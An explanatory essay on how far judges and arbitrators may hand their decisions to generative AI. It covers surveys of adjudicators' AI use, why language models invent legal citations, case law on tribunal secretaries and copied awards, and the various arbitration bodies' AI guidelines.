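# Limits on delegating decisions to AI in arbitration and the courts

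## How judges and arbitrators decide, and where AI enters

Judges and arbitrators, together called *adjudicators*, make binding decisions in legal disputes. A judge holds public office, while an arbitrator is a private decision-maker whom the parties choose or agree to let someone else appoint. An arbitrator's binding decision is called an award. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, adjudicators have had easy access to generative AI, which is software, chiefly large language models, that produces text in response to instructions. Some now use it to summarise evidence, look up law and draft rulings. Nearly every body that governs adjudicators has responded that the person appointed to decide must decide personally (the non-delegation rule). How much work an adjudicator can hand over without breaking that rule depends on what deciding a case consists of and what happens when the result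 is wrong.

### Courts and arbitration

Governments appoint most judges, voters elect some in many American states, and litigants get whichever judge the court assigns. In arbitration, the parties' contract determines how the arbitrator is chosen. According to *A Human in the Loop* (Heep, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026), the International Chamber of Commerce appoints an arbitrator when the parties cannot agree on one, while the American Arbitration Association asks the parties to rank a list of candidates and appoints from the rankings. Either way, the parties have a say in who decides their case, and many use it to get a specialist.

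A court's power over a defendant comes from the law and does not require the defendant's consent, while an arbitrator's power comes from an agreement between the parties, usually a clause in a contract they signed before the dispute arose. That agreement can also set the procedure, including, in principle, how the arbitrator may use AI.

Court judgments are normally public and give reasons. Arbitral awards often go unpublished or are heavily redacted, as Heep and colleagues note, and some contain no reasons. Users of arbitration mostly prefer to limit publication. In a survey by the law firm White & Case and Queen Mary University of London (White & Case, 2025), 39% of respondents would publish commercial awards with redactions and 10% would publish them in full. If AI invents a case, anyone can catch the false citation in a published judgment, but only the parties and their lawyers can catch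 it in a confidential award.

Courts and arbitration differ most in how they correct mistakes. A losing litigant can usually appeal, and the appeal court will review the law afresh and the facts more cautiously. Arbitration has no general right of appeal. The loser can ask the courts of the seat, the arbitration's legal home, to set the award aside, but only on narrow grounds that mostly concern fair procedure and the limits of the arbitrator's authority. A plain error of law is generally not enough, though England allows appeals on points of law unless the parties exclude them, as they often do. In other countries, the 1958 New York Convention obliges states to enforce a foreign award unless one of a similarly short list of grounds applies. An arbitrator who relies on a case that a language model made up may therefore issue an award that is wrong but final, whereas the same mistake by a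 trial judge would give the loser an obvious ground of appeal.

### Nine functions

Deciding a case is several jobs, and AI has entered them unevenly. One workable division has nine parts.

1. Managing the case, which means setting the timetable and running the hearings. Federal judges in the United States are trying AI for jury instructions and for questions to put at hearings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026).
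2. Summarising the record of briefs, transcripts and exhibits. Some judges use AI to condense long filings, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*.
3. Researching law. AI tools find cases and statutes, summarise doctrine and write primers on unfamiliar subjects, often inside established services such as Westlaw. Anthony Porcelli, a magistrate judge in Florida, has used one in the middle of a hearing to research a question that had just come up.
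4. Finding facts and judging credibility: what happened, and whom to believe. AI tools sort documents, extract relevant passages and pick out factual patterns, and the adjudicator does the believing.
5. Interpreting and applying law, which means settling what a rule or clause means and what follows from it. The AAA's "AI arbitrator", a system for construction disputes decided on documents alone, does this in draft. It analyses the evidence, applies the law and proposes an award, according to Blakes' *From Algorithms to Awards* (2026), a Canadian law firm's bulletin.
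6. Exercising discretion, or choosing among outcomes that the law permits, such as who should bear the costs. The use that practitioners accept here is arithmetic: totalling costs, damages and interest.
7. Deliberating, alone or with fellow panel members, until a conclusion forms. Some practitioners favour AI as a check on work the arbitrator has already done. Since March 2026 the AAA has also offered parties a simulator that produces non-binding decisions, so that they can gauge their chances.
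8. Writing reasons. Judges use AI for procedural histories and for editing, and the AAA's system writes a full first draft.
9. Signing and answering for the result. Here AI has no accepted role. In the AAA's scheme a human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it where necessary and issues the award.

In practice, summarising and drafting are hard to separate from deciding. Whoever summarises a case chooses what to leave out, and so begins to find facts. As one interviewee told White & Case, "Summarising the facts is part of the cognitive process of decision-making." Writing is part of deliberating in much the same way. An arbitrator surveyed for Katz and Gough's *Generative AI and the National Academy of Arbitrators* (2025) feared that AI writing "would rob me of the thought process to reach a conclusion". Both worries predate AI, since judges have long taken summaries and drafts from law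 clerks, and arbitrators from tribunal secretaries.

### How a language model writes, and why it invents cases

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes a text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again, until the answer is complete. The probability of a text of *n* tokens is therefore p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁), where each factor depends on all the tokens before it. Developers first set the numbers by training the network to predict a very large body of existing writing. They then train it further on worked examples and on ratings of its answers, so that it answers questions rather than merely continuing them. One respondent told White & Case that this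 is "predictive text on steroids", which describes the mechanism fairly but is a poor guide to ability, because predicting the next step of a legal argument well takes considerable legal competence.

Invented cases result from this procedure. A legal citation has a fixed form, with two party names, a volume number, an abbreviation for the law report, a page and a year. That form is so common in the training text that the network reproduces it almost perfectly. The details of an obscure case may appear only a few times, so the network learns them less well. When a user asks for authority on a narrow point, tokens that look like a citation become highly probable whether or not a matching case exists, and the network generates them one by one without checking a law report. Lawyers call the result a hallucinated authority, a term that also covers a real case cited for a claim it does not support.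 Both kinds read as fluently as a correct citation, so readers cannot detect them by tone.

Legal publishers reduce the problem by having the software search a real database and add the results to the model's prompt before it answers. This removes many of the fictitious cases but does less about real cases described wrongly, as Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. Court files contain both kinds of error. Heep and colleagues describe a 2025 English High Court matter in which a solicitor submitted 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. They also describe an April 2026 decision in which the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, removed a lawyer from a case. Staff had drafted the briefs with CoCounsel, a specialist product from Westlaw's publisher, and the briefs contained three quotations that appear in no legal authority.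 By the end of 2025, courts around the world had written more than 700 decisions about hallucinated content, 90% of them that year, according to Cameron (2026) in *Reports of my depth are greatly exaggerated*. Adjudicators can encounter the problem both in the parties' filings and in their own chambers' research.

### How many adjudicators use AI, and for what

The most recent study of arbitration is *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), which the American Arbitration Association published in September with Jus Mundi, a legal research company. The two organisations found that arbitration professionals who use AI regularly trust it significantly more than those who do not. This comparison cannot establish the title's suggestion that using AI increases trust, because people who already trust a tool are more likely to start using it. Both organisations sell AI products to the profession.

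The clearest count of arbitrators who use AI dates from late 2024, when Katz and Gough surveyed the National Academy of Arbitrators, a North American body of labour and employment arbitrators. Of the 219 members who answered, out of about 600, 13% had used generative AI in their professional work. Cameron, who belongs to the academy's AI study group, notes that the members' average age is well over 70. Cameron also asked 15 arbitrators in Southern California whether they used AI. Twelve did not, and one admitted to using it to summarise material in a live practice. These figures come from an elderly and specialised group two years ago, and they probably understate use today.

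White & Case collected far more questionnaires, 2,402, but most respondents were not arbitrators. According to Conflict of Laws' *The 2025 International Arbitration Survey* (2025), 35% were counsel, 17% were arbitrators and 14% were both. About 64% had used AI for factual or legal research in the previous five years, while 71% had never used it to evaluate legal arguments. The firm also asked which tasks arbitrators could properly give to AI if the tribunal oversaw the process and reviewed the output.

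The best evidence on judges comes from Jaitley and colleagues, a team based at Northwestern University that includes a sitting federal judge. In December 2025 they emailed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 responded. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The first figure has a margin of sampling error of about nine percentage points either way. Judges with strong views for or against AI may also have been more likely to reply, and only six respondents were appeals judges.

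The table below roughly compares the three surveys. The first column counts all the judges who answered the question on tasks, the second counts only arbitrators who already use AI, and the third shows opinions about what is proper.

| Task | Federal judges who use AI for it (Jaitley and colleagues) | AI-using arbitrators who use it for this (Katz and Gough) | Respondents who think it appropriate for arbitrators (White & Case) |
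|---|---|---|---|
| Searching or summarising the record | 15.5% (reviewing documents) | 46% search documents; 33% summarise briefs or case law | 66% (summarising) |
| Researching law | 30.0% | 29% (prior awards or decisions) | – |
| Weighing the merits | 4.5% "inform decisions"; 1.8% "make decisions" | – | 31% |
| Drafting procedural or standard parts | – | 17% | 60% |
| Drafting the decision or its reasons | 1.8% draft documents filed in cases; 2.7% edit them | 4% draft; 21% edit | 23% |

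The small percentages here represent very few people. The 4% of AI-using arbitrators who had drafted an actual decision with AI were one person, and the 1.8% of judges who used AI to "make decisions" were two. The questionnaire had no question about what those two judges meant by it. Still, in all three columns, use or approval is highest for preparing the case and drops sharply for deciding the merits and writing the reasons.

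The headline rates of AI use are uncertain because they depend on how the question is worded. Jaitley and colleagues first showed judges a list of products, including Westlaw's AI research tool, and 38.4% said they never used any of them. When the next question asked about tasks, 51% said they did not use AI in their work. Fifteen of those judges had just reported using at least one of the listed products, a mismatch that may come from oversight, infrequent use or both. Katz and Gough found the same problem on a smaller scale, with 13% saying yes to a general question about generative AI and 17% picking at least one tool from a list. Some adjudicators may also not count the AI inside a familiar research service as AI.

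Several judges also said they did not know how their staff use AI. While 30.0% use it for legal research themselves, 39.8% reported that others in their chambers do. One judge described a law clerk who wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for a memo on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases the tool cited were fake. A clerk in a hurry could pass such a memo to a judge who has never used an AI tool. One in five judges formally prohibits AI use in chambers, a third permit it, and about a quarter have no official policy.

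Outside the federal courts, the figures are rougher. In spring 2025, 17% of 443 state, county and municipal judges and court staff said their court was using generative AI, according to LawNext's *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises* (2025), although 68% reported staff shortages, which might have encouraged its use. UNESCO's *Draft Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2024) report that in 2023, 44% of the "judicial operators" UNESCO surveyed were already using tools such as ChatGPT for work, and 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or offered training. That survey drew over 500 responses from 96 countries, according to ITU's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary*. Use is unlikely to have fallen since 2023, so the gap between the two surveys more likely reflects who answered and whether they were asked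 about their own use or their court's.

The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* summarises hour-long interviews that researchers held in October and November 2025 with 13 state and federal judges, chosen as early adopters. All 13 were using the technology, each in a different way, and said its main benefit was saving time. They all agreed that judges must remain "the deciders". Their agreement carries more weight than the same answer from sceptics would, because these were the judges most at ease with AI.

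## The duty to decide personally

The early adopters who wanted judges to remain "the deciders" were restating a rule that lawyers had developed for human assistants long before AI. Lawyers derive this rule from four older principles rather than from any single statute or treaty. Each principle protects something different, so an adjudicator can respect one and still break another.

### Where the rule comes from

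The most general rule against delegating decisions is the Latin maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, meaning that someone who holds delegated power may not pass it on. Common lawyers apply it to trustees, agents, officials and adjudicators. It forbids transferring the power to decide unless whoever granted that power permits it. It does not forbid help, and it does not define how much help amounts to a transfer. The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees Canada's federally appointed judges, tells judges that they may not delegate their decisions to a judicial assistant, an administrative assistant or a computer program, whatever their capabilities. A Québec judge quoted this guidance, and Barry Sookman's blog reproduces it.

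An arbitrator's appointment is also personal (lawyers call it *intuitu personae*). The parties chose the arbitrator for expertise, temperament or reputation, so a substitute will not do, even a better one. In the English High Court's *P v Q and Ors* (2017), the leading English decision on tribunal secretaries, Mr Justice Popplewell quoted the treatise writer Gary Born, who says an arbitrator cannot delegate deciding the case, attending hearings and deliberations, or evaluating the submissions and evidence. Each member of a panel has this duty separately, so two arbitrators cannot leave the thinking to the third. The principle that the appointment is personal has less force in court because litigants do not choose their judge.

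The best-known statement of the principle that whoever decides must hear is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936). A federal statute let the Secretary of Agriculture fix the maximum rates that agents could charge for trading livestock at stockyards, but only after a full hearing. Agents in Kansas City alleged that the Secretary had signed a rate order without hearing or reading the evidence or considering the arguments, and knew the case only from talking to department staff. The trial court struck out these allegations, but the Supreme Court restored them, holding that "the one who decides must hear". Chief Justice Hughes used "hear" loosely, allowing examiners to take the evidence and subordinates to sift and analyse it, provided that the deciding officer personally considered and appraised it. When the case returned, the Court held the order void in *Morgan v. United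 States* (1938) because the Secretary had adopted findings prepared by the department's own side of the case without giving the agents a chance to answer them.

Finally, secrecy of deliberations lets adjudicators speak freely to each other and change their minds. Outsiders may not take part, and insiders may not report what happened. The Québec judge suggested that a decision-maker who feeds confidential material to an AI tool may breach this secrecy. But secrecy also makes breaches of the other three principles hard to prove. In the 1938 *Morgan* decision, the Supreme Court said that courts should not probe the Secretary's mental processes, and in a later round of the same litigation it compared such questioning to cross-examining a judge. A party who suspects that someone else made the decision usually has to prove it without evidence from the deliberations.

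### Law clerks and masters

Law clerks are junior lawyers who work for a judge. In many American chambers they research the law, write memos recommending an outcome and draft opinions. The litigants see none of this work, and courts treat the practice as ordinary. Popplewell reasoned that a judge who receives a clerk's opinion can still form an independent one. He thought the danger of undue influence might be greater for arbitrators without judicial training, because judges are used to deciding independently with a clerk's help. The judge's published reasons and the possibility of appeal offer some protection against a clerk's mistakes.

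A court can appoint a master, an outsider who is often a practising lawyer or retired judge, to supervise the exchange of documents, calculate damages or find facts. Under the American federal rules, the master normally gives a report to the parties as well as the judge. The parties can object to it, and the judge ordinarily decides the objections afresh. Courts allow a good deal of delegation on these terms, but there are limits. In *La Buy v. Howes Leather* (1957), a district judge in Chicago with a crowded docket sent two complicated antitrust cases to a master for trial. The Supreme Court called this "little less than an abdication of the judicial function".

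The Court was more lenient in *United States v. Raddatz* (1980). A magistrate judge, a junior federal judge, heard witnesses on whether prosecutors could use a defendant's statements, believed the government's agents, and recommended allowing the statements. The district judge accepted the recommendation after studying the record, without seeing the witnesses. The Supreme Court upheld the procedure because the district judge made the final decision and could have reheard the witnesses. So even on credibility, where seeing the witness seems to matter most, an adjudicator may rely on a hearing someone else conducted, at least if the parties know about it and can object.

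### Tribunal secretaries and *P v Q*

A tribunal secretary's role falls somewhere between a clerk's and a master's. The parties know who the secretary is and normally consent to the appointment, but they do not see the secretary's work. Arbitral institutions disagree about what that work may include. According to Aceris Law's *Can Arbitrators Ask Artificial Intelligence for Its View on Legal Issues?* (2026), the London Court of International Arbitration (LCIA) contemplates secretaries preparing first drafts of awards if the parties approve and the tribunal supervises. The International Chamber of Commerce tells arbitrators that having a secretary does not release them from personally reviewing the file and drafting their decisions.

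Practitioners disagree too. Popplewell cited a 2012 survey in which 95% of respondents supported the use of secretaries. About 69% approved of secretaries doing legal research, 60% drafting procedural orders, 45% drafting parts of the award and 39% analysing the parties' submissions. In a smaller survey a year later, only 16.5% would let secretaries take part in deliberations. White & Case's respondents were likewise more willing to let AI draft procedural passages than the decision itself.

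*P v Q* began when the chairman of a three-member LCIA tribunal mistakenly emailed a paralegal at the claimant's law firm instead of the tribunal's secretary. The chairman had forwarded a letter from the claimant's lawyers with the question "Your reaction to this latest from [Claimant]?" The claimant then compared time sheets for three procedural decisions and argued that the secretary had done the tribunal's job. On the longest, a ruling of some 65 pages on document production, the secretary had billed 33 hours, the chairman 45 and the other two arbitrators 10 and 13.5. The LCIA rejected the delegation complaint but removed the chairman for unrelated remarks at a conference. The claimant went to court to have the other two arbitrators removed as well.

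In P v Q, Popplewell J rejected a challenge to arbitrators over their use of a tribunal secretary. He held that each arbitrator must bring "his own personal and independent judgment" to the decision, take account of both sides' submissions and use reasonable diligence. A secretary may analyse submissions and draft procedural orders without displacing that judgment. Even asking for the secretary's opinion on the merits of a procedural question is not necessarily improper. The surest way to prevent undue influence, and the best practice, is to give a secretary no task that involves expressing a view on the substance. Falling short of best practice is not by itself misconduct.

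The case is often cited for more than it establishes. The disputed decisions were procedural, the parties had agreed to the secretary without limiting the role, and the claimant had not shown that any decision might have come out differently. The court also relied heavily on the arbitrators' written account that they had read the papers and formed a preliminary view before the chairman's drafts arrived, and nobody challenged their honesty. The claimant also lost a separate application for the messages between the arbitrators and the secretary, which is the subject of the Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *P v Q*.

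### The Yukos awards

A far larger dispute tested the rule on a final award. In 2014 a tribunal sitting in The Hague ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of Yukos, a bankrupt oil company. Russia asked the Dutch courts to set the awards aside, partly because of the role of the tribunal's assistant, Valasek, a lawyer whom the tribunal had introduced as a contact person. *The Yukos Appeal Decision on the Role of Arbitral Tribunal's Secretaries*, by Puertas and Álvarez, reports that Valasek billed 2,625 hours in the second phase of the case, against an average of 1,661 for each arbitrator, while two other secretaries handled the administration. Russia also hired two linguists, who compared the awards with earlier writing by Valasek and the arbitrators. One attributed to Valasek at least 60–70% of the chapters on preliminary objections, liability and damages, and the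 other at least 41%. Both said they were more than 95% certain.

The Hague Court of Appeal rejected the complaint in 2020 without deciding whether the linguists were right. The judges reasoned that linguists can identify who wrote a text, but not whether the writer acted alone or on the instructions and responsibility of someone else. They also rejected Russia's suggestion that an assistant might write memos but not the decisive parts of an award. The test in either case was whether the arbitrators "check these texts for correctness and completeness" and take responsibility for them, and Russia had not argued that they accepted the drafts indiscriminately. Delegating the substantive decisions to Valasek, or giving him final responsibility for part of the awards, would have been a serious breach. The tribunal should have told the parties more about his role, but that lapse was not serious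 enough to undo the awards.

The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2021) dismissed Russia's appeal on this point without giving reasons, as Dutch law allows when a complaint raises no question important to the development of the law. It sent the case to Amsterdam on a separate issue about alleged fraud. In October 2025 it upheld the awards in a final ruling, according to Wilts (2025) in *Dutch Supreme Court maintains Yukos awards in final ruling*. The reasoning about Valasek therefore has only the appeal court's authority, and that court's judges said they were not setting a general test.

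Puertas and Álvarez, two lawyers in Barcelona who broadly support the ruling, concede that some will think it demands evidence a challenger can hardly obtain. Russia had asked for a rough breakdown of Valasek's tasks. The body administering the arbitration refused, citing the secrecy of deliberations, and the judges declined to infer anything from the refusal. Puertas and Álvarez think secrecy is a poor reason to withhold a general description of an assistant's work, since an assistant should have no part in the deliberations. Their argument seems right and applies at least as strongly to software.

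### An award copied from other awards

The Singapore Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *DJP and others v DJO* (2025), a case that did not concern a secretary. A contractor consortium claimed extra payment from the company managing India's new rail freight corridors because India had raised its minimum wage. Two other consortia had brought similar claims under similar contracts. The same retired Chief Justice of India presided over all three tribunals, but the co-arbitrators in this case did not sit on the other two. The consortium won on almost every issue. At least 212 of the award's 451 paragraphs came from the two earlier awards.

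Because of the copying, the tribunal quoted a price formula from a different contract, applied Indian instead of Singapore procedural law to interest and costs, and discussed a calculation that the losing party had never raised in this case. The winners argued that the president had merely taken a "short cut" to express conclusions properly reached, and that none of the errors changed the result. The court declined to weigh the errors individually, because the complaint was about the whole process and the errors were evidence of it.

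Chief Justice Menon gave three reasons for setting the award aside. First, a fair-minded observer would suspect that the tribunal had started from the earlier conclusions and never properly reconsidered them. Second, the parties had no chance to answer the borrowed material. Third, the president had material that the co-arbitrators lacked, although all arbitrators must have equal access to whatever the decision is based on. It made no difference whether the co-arbitrators knew. In *P v Q*, by contrast, an arbitrator was not answerable for a colleague's improper delegation. The two positions are compatible because the English claimant wanted to remove the co-arbitrators, while the Singapore court had to decide whether the award could stand.

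The court also explained why copying may do more damage in arbitration than in litigation. A Singapore trial judge once reproduced one side's submissions down to a typing error. The appeal court gave that judge's reasoning no weight, went through the evidence itself and reached the same outcome. A court reviewing an award can only protect the process and cannot decide the dispute itself, because the parties gave that task to the arbitrators.

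### Control, authorship and forming a view

The three cases come from different legal systems and concern different remedies, but comparing them helps identify what the rule is about.

| Case | Whose words | Who formed the view | Who had the final say | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *P v Q* | Secretary and chairman | Each arbitrator, by their own unchallenged account | The arbitrators | Challenge failed |
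| Yukos | Assistant, perhaps for much of the key chapters | The arbitrators, as nobody proved otherwise | The arbitrators | Awards stood |
| *DJP v DJO* | Largely two earlier tribunals | Apparently settled before this case's arguments | The arbitrators | Award set aside |

Who wrote an award cannot be the test of whether the arbitrators decided the case personally. The Yukos awards were upheld although an assistant may have written most of the decisive chapters, while the Singapore award was set aside although the tribunal's president had signed the awards its text came from. *The Problem of Padawan*, on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog, likewise interprets recent decisions as allowing a secretary to prepare an entire first draft, so long as the arbitrators decide the substance.

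Control of the outcome is necessary but not enough. In all three cases the arbitrators could have changed any word before signing, yet the Singapore award was still set aside. The cases differ in whether the adjudicators formed their own view from the material in the case before them. Who wrote the text, the hours worked and the mistakes left in are all evidence of whether they did.

However, the courts differ in how much independent thought they require. The English court's formulation requires each arbitrator to bring their own judgment to the issue, while the Hague judges required only that the arbitrator check a draft and take responsibility for it. An arbitrator who had no opinion until a persuasive draft arrived, read it carefully and found nothing wrong would probably satisfy the Dutch judges but might not satisfy Popplewell. Courts have rarely had to choose between the two standards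 when the assistant was human, but software that produces a complete and fluent draft in a minute will make the choice harder to avoid.

### One memo, written twice

Suppose a contract caps a steel supplier's liability at $1 million except for "wilful default". The supplier stops delivering so that it can sell elsewhere at a higher price, and the buyer loses $6 million. The buyer says any deliberate breach is a wilful default, while the supplier says the phrase requires an intention to harm. The chair asks the secretary for a memo on the clause. The secretary sets out both readings, cites three cases and concludes that the cap does not apply.

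If the chair reads the submissions and reaches a tentative view before reading the memo, then looks up the three cases and argues the point with the other arbitrators, there is no breach under any of these decisions, although Popplewell would have preferred a memo without a conclusion. If the chair reads only the memo and pastes its reasoning into the award, the chair has done what the Kansas City agents accused the Secretary of Agriculture of doing. The case is harder if the chair reads the memo first and then reads the submissions with a conclusion already in mind. The Hague judges would probably accept this as checking. The Singapore judges worried about this anchoring effect, but they were dealing with concealed material and visible errors, and an accurate memo on the parties' own arguments involves neither.

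If an AI system had produced the same memo, word for word, the answer would be the same in all three situations, because the test concerns what the arbitrator did with the memo. To that extent, the analogy between secretary and software holds, but it is weaker for the safeguards that make courts comfortable with secretaries.

The parties in *P v Q* knew the tribunal secretary's name and had agreed to the appointment, and the LCIA runs conflict checks on secretaries. An AI system has no clients or former employer to check, but its developer may have commercial interests in the dispute, and one side's lawyers may have used the same model to write their submissions. A secretary who had helped to draft one side's submissions could not serve. Nobody has settled whether there should be an equivalent rule for AI models, or what it would be.

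Institutional rules require tribunal secretaries to be independent and maintain confidentiality. Aceris Law points out that an AI system has no equivalent personal obligations, and that the arbitrator may not be able to see how it processes or retains the information it receives. A contract with the provider can cover confidentiality, so this gap is the easiest to close.

The arbitrator alone answers to the parties for the award, whether assisted by a secretary or by software. But a secretary, unlike software, has a career to protect and so has a personal reason to get the memo right.

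The chair can ask the secretary who looked up a proposition where it came from. If the chair asks a language model to explain its choice of the buyer's reading, the model generates a new text that may not describe what produced the first. Checking the three cited cases takes about as long whether a secretary or a model supplied them. Uncited material is harder to check, because the model may have taken its idea of "wilful default" from a commentary that neither side has seen. Secretaries and arbitrators also draw on general knowledge, but in an earlier Singapore case the courts set aside part of an award because it drew on an arbitrator's past experience that the parties had no chance to address. If a point from outside the record might decide the case, the chair should put it to the parties.

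Using AI instead of a secretary would also change the evidence available to a later court. In *P v Q*, Popplewell could compare the secretary's hours with the chairman's, but there are no billed hours for an AI model. An AI system may keep a log of every prompt, which would be much better proof of who formed the view than any time sheet. However, the secrecy of deliberations might well keep that log from the parties, as it protected the tribunal's messages in that case.

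Commentators disagree mainly about how much these gaps matter. Rodríguez (2026), in *Where is the Line?*, argues that the limits on secretaries could also apply to AI. On this view, an arbitrator who decides alone, outlines the decision and supervises AI in writing a first draft has not delegated the decision, and need not disclose the drafting unless the parties have agreed otherwise. An arbitrator who lets AI decide breaches the mandate, even with full disclosure and a flawless result. Aceris Law accepts that some uses of AI resemble a secretary's work, but considers the analogy inexact, and more so as the system moves from finding material to weighing the parties' positions. In April 2026, before either commentary appeared, a Québec court set aside an award after finding that the arbitrator had delegated part of the task to AI.

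The two positions are closer than they sound, because they concern different stages of the arbitrator's work. Rodríguez's example is safe because the arbitrator decides before the software writes anything. Aceris Law's doubts concern prompts such as "Which party has the stronger argument?", which an arbitrator types before deciding. Popplewell's advice about secretaries applies unchanged to those prompts. The chair can ask for the best authorities on each reading of "wilful default" without asking which reading is right.

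## What arbitrators are told about AI

In *P v Q* and the Yukos case, judges reviewed help that arbitrators had already accepted. Arbitrators need advice before they use a chatbot, and since April 2024 several arbitration bodies have offered some. In September 2026 California went further and added a non-delegation rule for generative AI to its arbitration statute. The arbitration bodies and California all leave the decision with a person, but they differ on how much legal analysis the arbitrator may take from software and on whether a party who objects can prevent it.

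### Five sets of guidance

The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center (SVAMC), which promotes arbitration of technology disputes, published the first AI guidelines for arbitration in April 2024. The SCC Arbitration Institute in Stockholm followed that October. In spring 2025 the AAA and the Vienna International Arbitral Centre (VIAC) issued short texts. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb), a London-based professional body, published its much longer *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration (2025)* in March 2025 and updated it in September. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reviewed most of this guidance and found a consensus that arbitrators may use AI but must oversee it, check its output and make the decision themselves.

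None of these texts binds an arbitrator by itself. The SVAMC guidelines apply if the parties agree to them, the tribunal orders it or an institution adopts them. Stockholm offers advice "without imposing specific obligations", and VIAC meant its note to help parties discuss AI. Ciarb supplies a template contract and two draft procedural orders that parties or tribunals can use to give its guideline some force in a particular case. If nobody has adopted a guideline, an arbitrator who ignores it breaks no rule. The losing party might still cite it as evidence of good practice, but in *P v Q* falling short of best practice was not misconduct.

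The AAA's guidance probably influences its arbitrators more than its legal status suggests, because they depend on the AAA for appointments. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that arbitrators must exercise independent human judgment, verify AI outputs against trusted sources and tell the parties which tools they use. The AAA used softer terms in a letter to California legislators, which appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026). It described the guidance as encouraging arbitrators to use AI to streamline tasks and improve their work, within the ethics codes that already apply to them.

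The table compares the five texts with California's new statute.

| Text | What stays with the arbitrator | Disclosure and consent | Checking | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMC, April 2024 | The personal mandate, above all the decision | No general duty to disclose, but parties must hear of AI information from outside the record before the arbitrator relies on it | Arbitrators may not assume that unverifiable sources exist | Applies by agreement, order or adoption |
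| Stockholm, October 2024 | Decision and reasoning | Tribunals should ideally disclose AI use in researching, interpreting or applying law and facts | Human oversight | Advice |
| AAA, March 2025 | Independent judgment | Arbitrators tell the parties which tools they use | Against trusted sources | Guidance to the AAA's arbitrators |
| Ciarb, March 2025, updated September | Decision, and tasks that could influence it | Arbitrators consult the parties and refrain if they disagree | Independent verification plus the arbitrator's own research | Advice unless adopted |
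| Vienna, April 2025 | Decision | The arbitrator chooses whether to disclose | Ethical rules and professional standards | Aid to discussion |
| California, from January 2027 | "Any part" of the decision-making process | Parties must hear of AI information from outside the record beforehand and, where practical, may comment | No express rule | Statute |

Several of the busiest institutions have published nothing comparable. In February 2026, Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* listed the LCIA and the international centres in Singapore, Hong Kong and Dubai among those without an AI guideline, although the Dubai centre was already training its staff on AI research tools. The International Chamber of Commerce set up a task force in 2025 but had issued no guidance of its own by April 2026, when Lewis Silkin reviewed the field. JAMS, the AAA's main American competitor, had written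 rules only for disputes about AI systems. Arbitrators in these institutions' cases must reason by analogy from the institution's rules on tribunal secretaries, if it has any, or borrow another body's AI guidance. Faegre Drinker suggests that parties before the LCIA look to Ciarb's.

### Whether a party can refuse

Ciarb gives the parties the most control, but its guideline, template agreement and longer draft order each treat a party's objection differently. Under article 9.1 of the guideline, arbitrators should let the parties comment on any AI tool the arbitrators propose to use. If the parties disagree about a tool, the arbitrators should not use it, so one party's objection is enough. Even if both sides approve, the arbitrators should consider whether using it is wise.

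The template agreement is more permissive. The tribunal may use any AI tools it thinks appropriate if it discloses the use in advance, and the agreement gives the parties no right to object.

The longer draft order sets up a procedure for "High Risk" uses, which include any use with the potential for "non-human influence on the award". The tribunal must describe the proposed use in writing. The parties then have 14 days to file objections and can ask for a hearing. Within 14 days of the hearing, the tribunal may decide to go ahead despite their objections if it explains in writing how it will reduce the risks the parties identified.

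The guideline partly resolves this conflict by providing that it prevails over the template agreement where the two differ. Parties who sign the template without reading the guideline may therefore give each other a veto that their contract appears to leave out. Anyone using the documents would do better to decide whether the parties should have a veto and write that down.

The SVAMC drafters chose not to impose a general duty to disclose AI use. They thought AI was so widespread and changing so fast that fixed disclosure criteria might create more problems than they solved. The survey of federal judges supports part of this concern, because adjudicators cannot reliably disclose AI they overlook in a familiar research product. A list of every search engine and spelling checker would give the parties no useful information.

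The argument for disclosure is stronger for arbitrators than for the parties' lawyers. A party can read and attack whatever the other side's lawyers file, but cannot see the tribunal's prompts, which the secrecy of deliberations will usually keep hidden even after the award. Stockholm's approach seems the most workable because it ties disclosure to the task. A tribunal would disclose using AI to interpret a clause, but would have no reason to disclose using software to correct its grammar.

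Ciarb also advises each member of a tribunal to consult the others about AI tools. If a chair privately asks a model to assess the case and brings its answer to the deliberations without disclosing the source, this creates the kind of imbalance the Singapore court objected to in *DJP v DJO*.

### Legal analysis that the arbitrator then checks

The sharpest disagreement is over whether an arbitrator may ask AI for legal analysis, verify the answer and rely on it. Under Article 8.2 of the Ciarb guideline, the strictest passage on this point, tribunals should avoid delegating tasks "such as legal analysis, research and interpretation of facts and law" if this could influence a procedural or substantive decision.

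Taken literally, that advice excludes almost all AI legal research, because arbitrators research a point in order to decide it. But article 8.1 lets arbitrators use AI to improve the quality of their decision-making. Article 8.3 tells them to verify AI output and do their own research, with AI in a supporting role, and verification would be unnecessary if the output could not affect the decision. The three articles are consistent only if "delegating" means letting the software do the work instead of the arbitrator. On that reading, arbitrators may use AI research to supplement their own.

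The Stockholm text encourages tribunals to disclose when they use AI to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts. It treats such use as ordinary, though worth disclosing, whereas Ciarb warns against delegating nearly the same tasks. Both forbid the tribunal to delegate the decision itself.

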